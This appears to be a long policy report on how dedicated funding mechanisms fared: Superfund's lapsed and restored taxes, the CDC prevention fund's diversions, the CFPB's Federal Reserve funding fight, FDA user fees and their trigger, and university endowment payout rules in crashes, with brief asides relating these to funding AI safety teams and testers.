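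A legislature can reserve a tax for a programme and still limit how much the programme spends. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) states that Congress had to appropriate Superfund's tax money each year before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, could use it. Whatever Congress did not appropriate stayed in the account. By 1996 the account held $3.8 billion that EPA had not committed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues*. That was nearly three times the programme's appropriation for the year.

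The prevention fund has almost the opposite design. It has no tax of its own and draws on the Treasury's general revenue, but the 2010 law appropriates a set amount every year with no end date. This is mandatory spending, which continues unless Congress passes a law to reduce or stop it.

### Superfund after its taxes lapsed

The Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up their own sites. Its trust fund pays to clean up sites whose polluters have gone bankrupt or cannot be found. Until the end of 1995, the fund's income came mainly from three taxes: 9.7 cents on each barrel of oil, up to $4.87 a ton on 42 chemicals, and 0.12% of a company's taxable income above $2 million. The taxes then expired, and Congress did not renew them.

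Cleanup continued because the account had a large balance, which was still $2.63 billion in September 1997, according to *Superfund* (1998), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. For fiscal 1998 Congress took $1.25 billion from the account and added $250 million of general revenue. By the end of fiscal 2003 the account had no uncommitted money left. General revenue for the programme rose to $700 million in 2000 and $1,258 million in 2004, according to figures that Stephenson, a GAO director, sent to Congress. The reserve supported Superfund for nearly eight years after its main income stopped, but it also let Congress put off deciding what would replace the taxes.

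A later GAO report, *Superfund* (2015), covers the programme from fiscal 1999 to 2013. Its figures are for nonfederal sites, which make up about 90% of the most contaminated sites on EPA's priority list.

| | 1999 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation, 2013 prices | About $2.0 billion | About $1.1 billion | −45% |
| Cleanup projects completed | 116 | 73 | −37% |
| Sites where all construction was finished | 80 | 13 | −84% |

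The appropriation fell by about 26% before adjusting for inflation. Inflation accounted for much of the rest of the decline in its real value, and it also eroded Britain's frozen science budget.

The shortage most clearly affected new work. EPA pays for projects already under way first, because stopping one halfway can let a site become contaminated again. New projects get what is left, and over the 15 years EPA delayed about a third of those that were ready to begin. In 2012 it started none of the 21 projects its ranking panel had considered, which would have cost about $117 million that year. After the 2009 economic stimulus law gave Superfund an extra $600 million, EPA started every project that was ready in 2009 and 2010, which suggests that a lack of money had been holding them back. Delay can also raise the eventual cost, since polluted groundwater spreads while a project waits.

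EPA officials told GAO that fewer sites were completed because the remaining sites were more complex, regional offices had lost staff and fewer sites were close enough to completion. The number of sites that could still reach completion fell from 630 to 428. But if EPA had finished the same share of them in 2013 as in 1999, it would have completed 54 sites instead of 13. Greater complexity probably explains part of that gap, but GAO did not estimate how much.

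The loss of the taxes may not fully explain the decline in appropriations. By Stephenson's figures, Congress cut the programme's appropriation from $1,573 million in 1993 to $1,354 million in 1995, while the taxes were still coming in. A full trust fund did not oblige Congress to spend the money, but once the fund was empty, nearly every dollar for cleanup had to compete with other uses of general revenue.

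The slowdown continued after GAO's study ended. The Public Interest Network (2022), which campaigns for the taxes, counted 91 cleanup actions begun in 1999 and 14 in 2021, when 37 construction projects could not start for lack of money.

### The taxes return, and the appropriation shrinks

Congress's 2021 infrastructure law restored the chemical tax at twice the old rates, from July 2022 until the end of 2031. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 brought back the oil tax permanently, at 16.4 cents a barrel with yearly rises for inflation. Congress did not revive the tax on company income. A third law, passed in December 2022, now lets EPA spend each year's receipts in the following year without another appropriation.

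The infrastructure law also gave Superfund a one-off $3.5 billion. EPA used part of it in 2022 to clear a backlog of 49 sites with construction projects waiting for money, according to an agency briefing (EPA, 2025). The taxes were originally meant to supplement the annual appropriation, according to the same briefing, but the fiscal 2024 spending law cut the appropriation by $744.5 million, and EPA used tax money to replace the lost funding.

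| Fiscal year | Annual appropriation, $ million | Tax money available, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,282 | 160 (amount EPA released) |
| 2024 | 537 | 1,440 |
| 2025 | 538 | 1,462 |
| 2026 | 283 | 1,610 |
| 2027 | 290 (requested) | 1,712 (forecast) |

Between 2023 and 2026 Congress cut Superfund's annual appropriation by about $1 billion. About 62% of the $1,610 million in tax money available in 2026 therefore replaced general revenue, and the other $610 million or so was an increase over the 2023 appropriation, before adjusting for inflation. In 2024 the tax money produced no increase, because EPA released $696 million of it, slightly less than Congress had cut. One-off money from the infrastructure law eased the change, but nearly all of it is committed. These figures come from EPA, GAO and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations*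 (2026).

Superfund's annual appropriations and tax receipts have to be considered together, because either one alone gives a misleading picture of the program. In *Superfund*, GAO testimony to a Senate committee, Gómez (2025) reported that annual appropriations had fallen from about $2.6 billion in 1999, evidently in recent prices, to $537 million in 2024, but that the program also had $1.44 billion in tax receipts available by then.

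The taxes have brought in less than the government expected. EPA's 2024 budget request forecast $2.5 billion for that year, but the Treasury collected $1.46 billion. For 2025, the forecast was $2.17 billion and collections were $1.61 billion. E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall* reported in 2024 that Congress had relied on the forecast revenue when it cut nearly $1 billion from EPA's budget, which left the cleanup programme with the shortfall.

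Superfund now depends mainly on two taxes, one on chemicals and one on oil. EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026) shows no annual appropriation in 2026 for long-term cleanup or for the main enforcement programme, which makes polluters pay. The chemical tax, which EPA expects to provide 44% of the tax money available in 2027, expires in 2031. In February 2026 Republicans introduced a bill to cut the oil tax, according to Inside Climate News' *New Jersey Leads the Nation in Superfund Sites*. Superfund had a $3.8 billion reserve when the original taxes lapsed. If EPA spends each year's receipts soon after they arrive, the reserve will be much smaller if the current taxes lapse.

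### What the prevention fund promised and delivered

Public health advocates had long wanted money for prevention that did not depend on the annual budget. A Senate committee proposed $80 billion over ten years. The Affordable Care Act, President Barack Obama's 2010 health insurance law, provided $15 billion over the same period, with annual funding set to rise from $500 million in 2010 to $2 billion from 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024) lists the amounts to 2023, and the Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) lists the later ones.

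| Fiscal year | Promised in 2010, $ million | After amendments, $ million | Delivered, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2011 | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| 2012 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 949 |
| 2014 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 928 |
| 2015 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 927 |
| 2016 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 932 |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 931 |
| 2018 | 2,000 | 900 | 841 |
| 2019 | 2,000 | 900 | 844 |
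| 2020 | 2,000 | 950 | 894 |
| 2021 | 2,000 | 950 | 896 |
| 2022 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 943 |
| 2023 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 943 |
| 2024 | 2,000 | 1,300 | At least 1,186 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,226 |
| 2026 | 2,000 | 1,525 | 1,438 |

The prevention fund received its full promised amount only in its first three years. In February 2012 Congress took $6.25 billion from it over the years 2013 to 2021 to help cover the cost of postponing a cut in the fees that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. A 2016 law, mainly about medical research and drug approval, took another $3.5 billion from later years. Laws in 2017, 2018 and 2022 each reduced the total further, although the 2018 law raised the amounts for some years.

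The fund's permanence probably made it a more attractive target. Cutting a permanent appropriation produces many years of savings, which Congress can immediately count against the cost of something else, whereas cutting an annual one saves money for only one year. Most of these laws listed the cuts to the fund in their savings sections.

Automatic cuts that Congress set up to reduce the deficit began in 2013 and have taken between 5% and 7% of the prevention fund in most years since. They had removed $671 million by 2023 and took another $87 million in 2026. Because the law applies the same percentage to many programmes, nobody had to make a case for spending less on prevention.

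The 2010 law let the health secretary choose which prevention programmes to support. In 2013 the secretary gave $454 million, almost half of that year's fund, to the agency that runs Medicare, to help people enrol in the Affordable Care Act's new insurance plans. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, received $463 million from the fund that year, down from $809 million in 2012. The health department argued that insured people get more screening and preventive care, which is partly true. But enrolling people in insurance is very different from the community health programmes that the fund's supporters had in mind, and both supporters and opponents objected.

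Over the 14 years to 2023, the fund delivered $12.3 billion of the $23 billion that the 2010 law had promised, or 53%. Amendments by Congress account for 94% of the shortfall and the automatic cuts for the rest. The $12.3 billion includes the $454 million for insurance, so other prevention work received less than that total.

### How fund money replaced the CDC's ordinary budget

Since fiscal 2014 Congress has used its annual spending laws to decide which programmes receive money from the prevention fund, and it has barred the health secretary from moving the money elsewhere. This stopped diversions like the one in 2013. The change also gave control of the fund to the committees that set the CDC's ordinary appropriation, so they could reduce one when the other rose.

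In 2026 the fund had a large increase because the amount set in law went up. The CDC's budget shows where the increase went.

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC money from the prevention fund | 1,186 | 1,398 | +212 |
| CDC ordinary appropriation | 7,938 | 7,706 | −232 |
| Total for core public health programmes | 9,248 | 9,227 | −21 |

The total also includes a small sister agency and a transfer from elsewhere in the health department, and the figures are rounded. Congress gave the CDC $212 million more from the fund but cut its ordinary budget by $232 million, so its programmes ended up with slightly less money than before.

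The same thing happened within individual programmes. The prevention fund's contribution to chronic disease prevention rose from $241 million to $449 million, but the programme's total only went from $1,434 million to $1,433 million because its ordinary appropriation fell by $209 million. For immunization, the fund's contribution fell by $86 million and ordinary money rose by $80 million, so the total barely changed. Congress seems to have decided how much each programme should get and then taken the money from whichever source was convenient.

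One year's figures cannot rule out that Congress would have cut the CDC anyway and that the fund saved it from a larger loss, but the longer record also suggests substitution. In 2023 prices, the CDC's core programmes received $9.62 billion in 2010, the fund's first year, and no more than that in any year to 2023. During those years the fund supplied between 7% and 13% of the total. If all of that money had been additional, the CDC should have grown noticeably larger than it was before the fund existed.

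The 2010 law stated that the money should increase prevention spending above its 2008 level, but it contained no maintenance-of-effort rule to hold the CDC's own appropriation steady. Such a rule might have embarrassed the committees into maintaining that appropriation, although a later Congress could have suspended the rule in the same spending law that cut the appropriation.

Substitution has also made established programmes depend on the fund. In 2023 it paid for 61% of the CDC's immunization programme and all of a $160 million grant that states use for preventive health. The White House's budget request for fiscal 2027 would abolish the fund. If Congress agreed and did not replace the money, the CDC's core programmes would lose about 15% of their 2026 funding, including money for work that ordinary appropriations covered before the fund existed.

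### Income, permission and purpose

Superfund lost its income when its taxes expired, without Congress having to act. Even before then, EPA needed yearly permission from Congress to spend the receipts, which limited what the taxes could achieve. EPA can now spend the receipts automatically, but the fund's income is again its weak point, partly because Congress has used the new taxes as a reason to withdraw general revenue.

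Congress repeatedly cut the prevention fund's authority to spend, though the law still appropriates money for it every year. In 2013, money meant for prevention openly paid for insurance enrolment. Since then the money has gone to prevention, but it has less visibly replaced other prevention funding and so added little to the total.

Even when Congress approves money, an agency may not spend it. By 13 May 2026, the health department had terminated 444 CDC grants under the second Trump administration, with $5.78 billion still unspent. These grants came from across the CDC's budget, not only from the prevention fund. Congress responded by writing the amounts for individual CDC programmes into its 2026 spending law. Previously, the amounts had been instructions that agencies were expected to follow. The law also required the department to give the appropriations committees at least three days'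 notice before ending a grant.

One part of Superfund has avoided most of these problems. When EPA settles with a polluter, it can put the money in a special account for that site. EPA can spend it without an appropriation, but only on the work that the settlement covers. These accounts held about $1.7 billion in 2013 and $3.7 billion at the end of fiscal 2025. Congress cannot easily use this money to justify cutting cleanup at other sites, because most of it cannot be spent there.

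The accounts are still on the Treasury's books, unlike money held by an outside trustee, and a new law could change their rules. At the end of fiscal 2025, 5% of the open accounts held about 71% of the money. A site whose polluter has disappeared may have no account, in which case its cleanup still depends on the taxes and on Congress.

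## Agency income outside the annual budget: the CFPB and the FDA

EPA can spend a polluter's settlement money without asking Congress, and some American regulators cover their running costs in a similar way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees mortgages, student loans and other financial products, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets nearly half of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but it can collect drug makers' fees only while Congress keeps ordinary funding above a set level.

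### The CFPB's claim on the Federal Reserve

Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after a financial crisis that risky mortgages had helped to cause. Lenders had an obvious reason to lobby against its budget every year, so the Act took the budget away from the appropriations committees. Each quarter the bureau's director decides how much money it reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve has to transfer that amount from its "combined earnings". The bureau can keep what it does not spend. A formula limits the yearly total:

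Cap = a fixed percentage × the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009 × the growth in labour costs since then

From 2013, the CFPB's funding cap was 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses of about $4.98 billion, adjusted for labour costs. The cap started at about $598 million and rose to $785.4 million in 2024.

The CFPB's funding formula survived hostile majorities in Congress for more than a decade. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to put the bureau under annual appropriations, but the Senate never took it up. Payday lenders then challenged the formula in court, arguing that the Constitution lets agencies spend only what Congress appropriates and that a standing claim on the central bank was not an appropriation. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–2 in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for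 the majority that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and authorizes spending from it for stated purposes. Under that definition, Congress does not have to set an exact amount or renew it every year.

Fourteen months later, Congress kept the formula but cut the percentage from 12 to 6.5 in a law that the president signed on 4 July 2025, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (January 2026). The cap fell from $598 million to $324 million before the adjustment for labour costs, which raised the new cap to about $445 million.

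Republicans passed the cut through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve tax and spending changes by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that this did not qualify for the procedure. Reconciliation covers spending that continues without a yearly appropriation, so the bureau's exemption from yearly appropriations also exposed its money to this faster route, much as the prevention fund's permanence made it a convenient source of savings. Even so, the bureau's opponents needed the presidency and both chambers of Congress to make the cut, and they left it with more than half of its old cap.

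### A director who does not ask for the money

The formula funds the CFPB only if its director requests the money. In January 2018 acting director Mick Mulvaney requested nothing for the quarter and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau could cover its expenses from its $177 million reserve. He requested money again the next quarter.

Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, went much further after becoming acting director in February 2025. He had said publicly that he wanted to shut the bureau down. In his first weeks he ordered staff to stop work and declined to draw money from the Federal Reserve, saying the bureau already had enough (Credit Slips, *CFPB Funding Sophistry from the Office of Legal Counsel*, 2025). The employees' union sued that February, and in March Judge Amy Berman Jackson temporarily barred mass layoffs. The bureau sent layoff notices to about 1,400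 workers in April, but the judge blocked them. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), an appeals panel overturned the judge's order in August, and the appeals court set aside the panel's decision in December.

Meanwhile, on 7 November 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2025) gave the administration another argument, concluding that "earnings" in the Dodd-Frank Act meant profits. The Federal Reserve pays banks interest on the money they keep with it, and since 2022 its interest costs had exceeded its income. On this reading it had no earnings for the bureau to draw on, and the director's only proper course was to report the shortage to Congress and the president. The bureau told the court that it expected to run out of money in early 2026.

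Judge Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December. She held that combined earnings meant "everything the Federal Reserve earns" and pointed out that the transfers had continued without trouble after the losses began in 2022. Her order added no new duty because, in her view, the earlier order to keep the bureau working already implied a duty to secure the money for it, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal district court clarifies CFPB injunction, rejects OLC funding theory* (2025). In January Vought requested $145 million for the first three months of 2026, though he said he disagreed with the ruling, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026).

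Two more judges have since ruled the same way. In March, in a case brought by three non-profit groups, Judge Edward Davila found that the administration had acted "arbitrarily, capriciously and contrary to law" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). In September, a third judge found the halt in funding both unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

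The administration reads "earnings" as profits, which has some basis in common usage. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) argues that reading the word as revenue creates a serious problem under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause. But the bureau had drawn money for more than two years while the Federal Reserve was making losses, and the Justice Department adopted the new reading only when the bureau's head wanted to close it. There would have been less room for dispute if the law had said "revenue" instead of "earnings".

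The CFPB's supporters succeeded in court, unlike the defenders of Britain's aid target. The Dodd-Frank Act has no ouster clause like the one in Britain's aid law, and some plaintiffs faced definite losses, such as employees who would have lost their jobs.

### The bureau at the end of 2026

The courts could make a director request money but could not make the bureau use it vigorously. Early in 2026 many employees were not working and had been told to be "work ready", according to American Banker's *With CFPB nominee lapse, Vought continues as acting director*. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* follow-up of 1 December 2026 found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dismissed or withdrawn 57% of its enforcement cases.

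| | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding cap | $785.4 million (2024) | About $445 million |
| Staff | About 1,720 (January 2025) | About 1,040 (July 2026) |
| New enforcement cases | 8 to 56 a year | 1 since the bureau changed its priorities |

The staff totals follow from GAO's finding that 679 people, almost 40% of the workforce, had left through retirement and voluntary departures. No mass layoff has taken effect. In June 2026 the appeals court blocked a revised plan to cut about two-thirds of the staff (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). In July a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and the union that paused layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee sent Brian Johnson's nomination to the full Senate in September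 on a party-line vote, but the Senate had not confirmed Johnson by early December.

It is hard to blame the lower cap for the collapse in the bureau's work, because Vought stopped work in February 2025, five months before Congress cut the cap. Enforcement also fell by far more than the money or the staff did. The funding formula blocked the bureau's opponents in Congress until 2025, and a lawsuit then restored the flow of money, but neither protected the bureau's work from the person in charge.

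A director who requested, say, $50 million a quarter and gave reasons might also be harder to defeat in court than Vought, who requested nothing and relied on a legal theory. The law lets the director determine what amount is "reasonably necessary", and a reasoned request would be an exercise of that judgement.

Vought defended the changes as a correction. In *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought* (2026), the acting director told senators that the bureau had been "weaponized, out-of-control" and had gone far beyond its legal mandate. There is a real democratic argument for the changes, since voters elected a president who opposed the bureau's methods and the bureau was designed to frustrate such changes. But Congress did not repeal the bureau's duties in 2025, and it cut neither the funding cap nor the mandate by more than half. A president who wanted the bureau gone could have asked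 Congress to abolish it.

### The FDA's fees and the funding floor

The FDA's fees follow a different logic. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug makers agreed to pay the agency to hire more reviewers so that it could decide on new drugs faster. In fiscal 2026 a full application cost about $4.7 million. The companies did not want their fees to replace public money, so the law contains a maintenance-of-effort rule, which people in the field call a trigger. It compares the FDA's ordinary appropriation for salaries and expenses with the one for fiscal 1997:

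Minimum ordinary appropriation = $820 million × (consumer price index now ÷ consumer price index in October 1996)

For fiscal 2025 the index had risen by a factor of about 1.94, so the FDA needed at least roughly $1.59 billion from Congress to keep its drug fees. It received about $3.5 billion. If Congress had cut that to $1.5 billion, the FDA would have had to refund all of the year's drug fees, well over $1 billion.

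The FDA can use the fees only if it also spends at least as much non-fee money on reviewing drugs as it did in 1997 (about $148 million), with the same adjustment for prices. The minimum for 2025 was about $288 million, and the law allows a shortfall of up to 3%.

The trigger gives Congress and the drug industry a shared reason to keep up the FDA's appropriation, but only when the appropriation is near the threshold. The threshold rises with prices, which have almost doubled since 1996, while the appropriation has more than quadrupled. In 2025 Congress could therefore have cut the appropriation by more than half without the agency losing any drug fees. A trigger based on the previous year's appropriation would respond to smaller cuts, but it would also turn a modest cut into a large one, because the agency would lose its fees as well. Lawmakers who wanted to shrink the agency might then use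 the trigger to do so.

The rule also moved money within the FDA. A 2002 GAO report found that drug review had taken a growing share of the agency's resources since the fees began, and other programmes a shrinking share. The FDA had to keep up spending on drug review from its ordinary budget, and Congress did not fully cover its rising pay costs, so managers took the difference from other programmes. Companies paid the fees for quicker decisions, and until 2002 the law did not let the agency spend that money on monitoring the safety of medicines already on sale. That monitoring depended on what was left of the ordinary budget.

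### Automatic cuts, shutdowns and layoffs

The automatic cuts of 2013, which also hit the prevention fund, took about 5% of the FDA's ordinary appropriation. The remaining $2.4 billion or so was roughly twice the minimum that the trigger required, so the trigger had no effect. The cuts also applied to the fees, because budget law treated them like other federal spending. As a result, the FDA could not use roughly $80 million that companies had paid. Congress released the money in January 2014, after months of complaints from the industry and patient groups.

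Shutdowns also stop the FDA from collecting new fees. Unlike the CFPB's income, the fees depend on each year's appropriation law, which must state how much the agency may collect. Without that law, the FDA cannot take new fees or accept new applications that require one, but it can still spend fees left over from earlier years. During the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, reviewers kept working on this balance, though the FDA's commissioner warned that the money for drug review would run out in early February. The agency suspended routine food inspections, which depend almost entirely on ordinary appropriations, and then brought back unpaid inspectors for the riskiest factories. During the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025, the FDA again turned away new applications that needed a fee, but planned to keep about 86% of its staff at work.

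A reserve therefore helped the FDA more in these weeks than the trigger did. It kept work going temporarily, as Superfund's balance had done after 1995, but only on the activities that the fees covered.

Fees gave the FDA only patchy protection against the 2025 staff cuts made by the health department, which controls the agency. In February the department dismissed hundreds of recently hired FDA employees, including medical device reviewers whose salaries came partly from fees, so dismissing them saved taxpayers little. The device industry's lobby group objected, and within days the agency asked many of those dismissed to return. In late March the department announced that it would cut another 3,500 FDA jobs, nearly a fifth of the total, and said the cuts would not affect inspectors or the reviewers of drugs, devices and food. Those who lost their jobs included policy experts, laboratory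 staff and people who arranged inspectors' travel, so the remaining reviewers and inspectors had less support.

The second funding condition may have been one reason to spare the drug reviewers, since dismissing too many of those paid from the annual budget could have made the fees unusable. The episode in February suggests a simpler explanation. Safety staff usually have few defenders outside their own office. But drug reviewers, unlike the travel office, make decisions that companies have paid for, and those companies will complain loudly if the reviewers are dismissed.

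### Whether fees make a regulator lenient

Critics see that loyalty as the main danger. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's human drugs programme, and every five years Congress has to renew the agency's power to charge them. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over the fees and what companies will get in return, mostly deadlines for reviewing applications. Congress then has little room to change the deal, because thousands of reviewers would lose their jobs if the fees lapsed. The current authority expires in September 2027.

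The best-known evidence concerns those deadlines. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two medical researchers reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems, including withdrawals from the market. FDA staff disputed the data. A 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues again found that approvals bunched just before deadlines and that those drugs had higher rates of withdrawals and severe safety warnings. They suspected that the deadline cut short the last stage of discussion. Difficult drugs may also take longest to review, and would have had more safety problems anyway.

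Faster review also has large benefits. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access to new drugs under the fee laws saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cost at most 56,000 years of life. On those figures, the fees did far more good than harm, even if a few approvals were hasty. The estimate is less useful for judging whether the FDA could have had the extra reviewers without the deadlines, which would have avoided some of the harm.

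Neither study isolates the effect of who pays. An applicant pays the FDA's fee when it submits a drug, and the fee is not refunded if the drug is rejected, so the FDA loses no money by rejecting it. The pressure comes from the renewal of the fee program every five years, and it falls on the whole agency.

Bank supervision provides a more direct test. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) uses kinks in the fee schedule, the bank sizes at which the rate changes, to separate the effect of fees from the effect of size. It finds that supervisors were more lenient towards banks that paid them more. An American bank can change its main supervisor by switching between a national and a state licence, taking its fees with it. A drug maker has no such choice because only the FDA can approve medicines for sale in the United States. The risk of leniency is therefore probably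 greatest where payers can choose their regulator, as AI developers might if they paid a fee but could pick their own testers.

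## University endowments in market crashes

A university that pays for research from an endowment doesn't need a director to ask for money, as the CFPB does, or a yearly law before it can collect fees, as the FDA does, because its trustees already control the capital. But that capital can lose value when markets fall. During the financial crisis, the endowments of American doctoral universities shrank from $370 billion in 2008 to $273 billion in 2009, according to Brown, Dimmock and colleagues' *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2010).

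### The payout rule

Roughly three-quarters of American universities with endowments use a moving average to decide how much to spend. A typical version is:

Payout = 5% × the average of the endowment's value at the start of this year and the two years before

Brown and colleagues illustrate the rule with an endowment that grows for three years and then loses $20 million. The bottom row below adds what the endowment would have paid out at 5% of each year's value.

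| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at start of year | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Payout under the rule | | | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Payout as a share of current value | | | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Payout without averaging | | | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In year 3 the average of $70, $80 and $90 million is $80 million, so the 5% payout is $4.0 million. The loss comes during year 4, but the payout in year 5 stays at $4.5 million because the average of $90, $100 and $80 million is still $90 million. The payout falls to $4.3 million in year 6 and would reach $4.0 million in year 7 if the endowment's value stayed at $80 million. Without averaging, the university's income would have dropped by 20% at once.

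While it delays cuts, the university is withdrawing 5.6% of a fund that has just shrunk. If markets recover, it will have avoided needless cuts, but otherwise it will still have to make them and will have less capital left to fund its remaining spending.

Some of the richest universities smooth their spending even more. In *Endowment Spending Rules*, Avery, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2024) describe Yale's policy, which adds 80% of last year's spending to 20% of the amount given by applying the long-term spending rate to the endowment, and then adjusts for inflation. Suppose a university with a 5% rate spends $50 million from a $1 billion endowment, which then falls to $750 million and stays there. Before inflation, the first payout to reflect the loss is 40 + 7.5 = $47.5 million. The next is $45.5 million, which is 9% below the original payout, after a 25% fall in the endowment.

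Trustees set their endowments' spending rules and can change them. Brown and Tiu (2013), in *The Interaction of Spending Policies, Asset Allocation Strategies, and Investment Performance*, followed more than 800 endowments from 2003 to 2011. Half changed their rule at least once, and about a quarter did so in an average year.

### Smoothing or insurance

Economists have offered two main accounts of what an endowment should do. James Tobin argued in 1974 that trustees should treat the university as immortal and favour no generation over another, so the endowment should provide a steady income and spread gains and losses over many years. Fischer Black and Robert Merton saw the endowment as one source of income among several, which works like insurance: trustees should spend more from it when tuition or government grants fall short. A safety team would want this insurance, since the team is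 most likely to lose its other funding in a bad year.

Brown and colleagues tested both accounts on about 200 doctoral universities between 1987 and 2009, a period that includes the dot-com crash and the financial crisis. They measured each year's investment gain or loss as a share of the university's annual costs. For a university whose endowment equals one year's budget, a 10% investment loss equals 10% of its budget. They then compared universities of the same type (public or private) in the same state and year, such as Northwestern and the University of Chicago. This removes the effect of a regional recession or a change in state funding that affects both.

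If universities were smoothing payouts, a gain or loss should barely change that year's payout, and gains and losses should have equal effects. If they were using endowments as insurance, payouts should rise when other income falls. Brown and colleagues found neither pattern. Universities generally followed their own payout rules after gains, but many paid out less than their rules required after losses. Among 69 universities whose exact rules were known, a loss equal to 10% of the budget lowered the payout to about half a percentage point of the endowment's value below the rule, or roughly a tenth of the average payout of about 5%. Brown and colleagues also found no consistent sign that universities drew more when government funding dropped.

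The result hardly changed when Brown and colleagues adjusted for legal limits on spending. For most of this period, states generally barred universities from spending out of a gift that had fallen below its original value, which could have been an innocent explanation for the result.

The first year of the crisis fits the pattern. NBER's *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010), a summary of an early draft of the study, reports that 43% of endowments raised their spending rate in the 2009 academic year and 25% lowered it. Averaging should have raised the rate at almost every university (see year 5 in the table), so the quarter that lowered it must have overridden or changed their rules.

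### Why presidents might protect the total

The underpayment came almost entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office. At these universities, a loss equal to 10% of the budget lowered the payout rate by 0.46 percentage points, but it had no significant effect elsewhere. Brown and colleagues call this endowment hoarding. They suggest that presidents want to leave behind a bigger endowment than they inherited, because their pay and reputation partly depend on it. More than two-thirds of presidents sit on the committee that oversees the investments, so they are in a position to act on that wish.

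This motive is believable, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 12% of the yearly observations fall inside that 10% band, and many of those were years of gains.

Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, dispute the finding itself. They object that Brown and colleagues count any return as a shock, even an expected one. By that measure, a university that kept all its money in a deposit paying 3% would record a positive shock every year. The statistical comparison partly corrects for this by subtracting each university's average return, but that average includes returns from later years, which nobody could have known at the time. Rosen and Sappington estimated shocks differently, for more than 700 universities over the same period, and found that payouts responded equally to positive and negative ones.

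Both results may be right, because most institutions in the larger sample are not research universities, and their presidents may care less about the size of the endowment. The disagreement also matters less to a research team than to the politicians who accuse universities of hoarding, because a payout that falls as readily as it rises still falls after a crash. Rosen and Sappington themselves cite the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown, who did case studies of five elite universities after 2008 and concluded that the universities did not use their endowments to avoid disruption to their budgets.

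Newer data have not settled the question. Avery and colleagues studied the tax filings of 187 private colleges from 2008–09 to 2021–22, but the only two bad years for investments were the first and the last, so they could not test what colleges do in a downturn. They did find that the colleges had room to spend more. Returns and gifts added an average of 10.5% a year to their endowments while spending took out 5.1%, and 85% of the endowments outgrew inflation.

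### Staff cuts and investments that are hard to sell

Universities employ fewer people when their endowments lose money. In the study by Brown and colleagues, a loss equal to 10% of the budget was associated with 2.9% fewer tenure-system faculty (professors who have tenure or could earn it) in the same year, and a further 6.1% fewer the next year. Support staff fell by 6.5% and maintenance workers by 4.3% in the first year, while the number of administrators did not change significantly. These figures are relative to similar universities with smaller losses, so some of the reductions were posts that a university would otherwise have added.

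The estimated faculty losses are surprisingly large. Under a 5% payout rule, an endowment loss equal to 10% of a university's budget eventually reduces its yearly income by only 0.5% of the budget. If the endowment is about as big as the budget, paying out half a percentage point less than the rule sets reduces income by roughly another 0.5%. A combined reduction of about 1% does not require a university to lose 9% of its professors. Fear of further losses may explain part of the gap. The estimates are also imprecise. The second-year figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 10%, and the first-year figure was 5.1% in the early draft.

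The harm a crash does to a university depends on what its endowment holds as well as how much it loses. Since the 1990s, universities have moved much of their money into hedge funds and private equity, which buys whole companies. Stakes in these funds are hard to sell quickly. The fund's managers decide when to return money, and they can call for more that the investor has already promised. In a crash, a university may therefore have to sell ordinary shares at low prices to pay its staff, or else cut its payroll.

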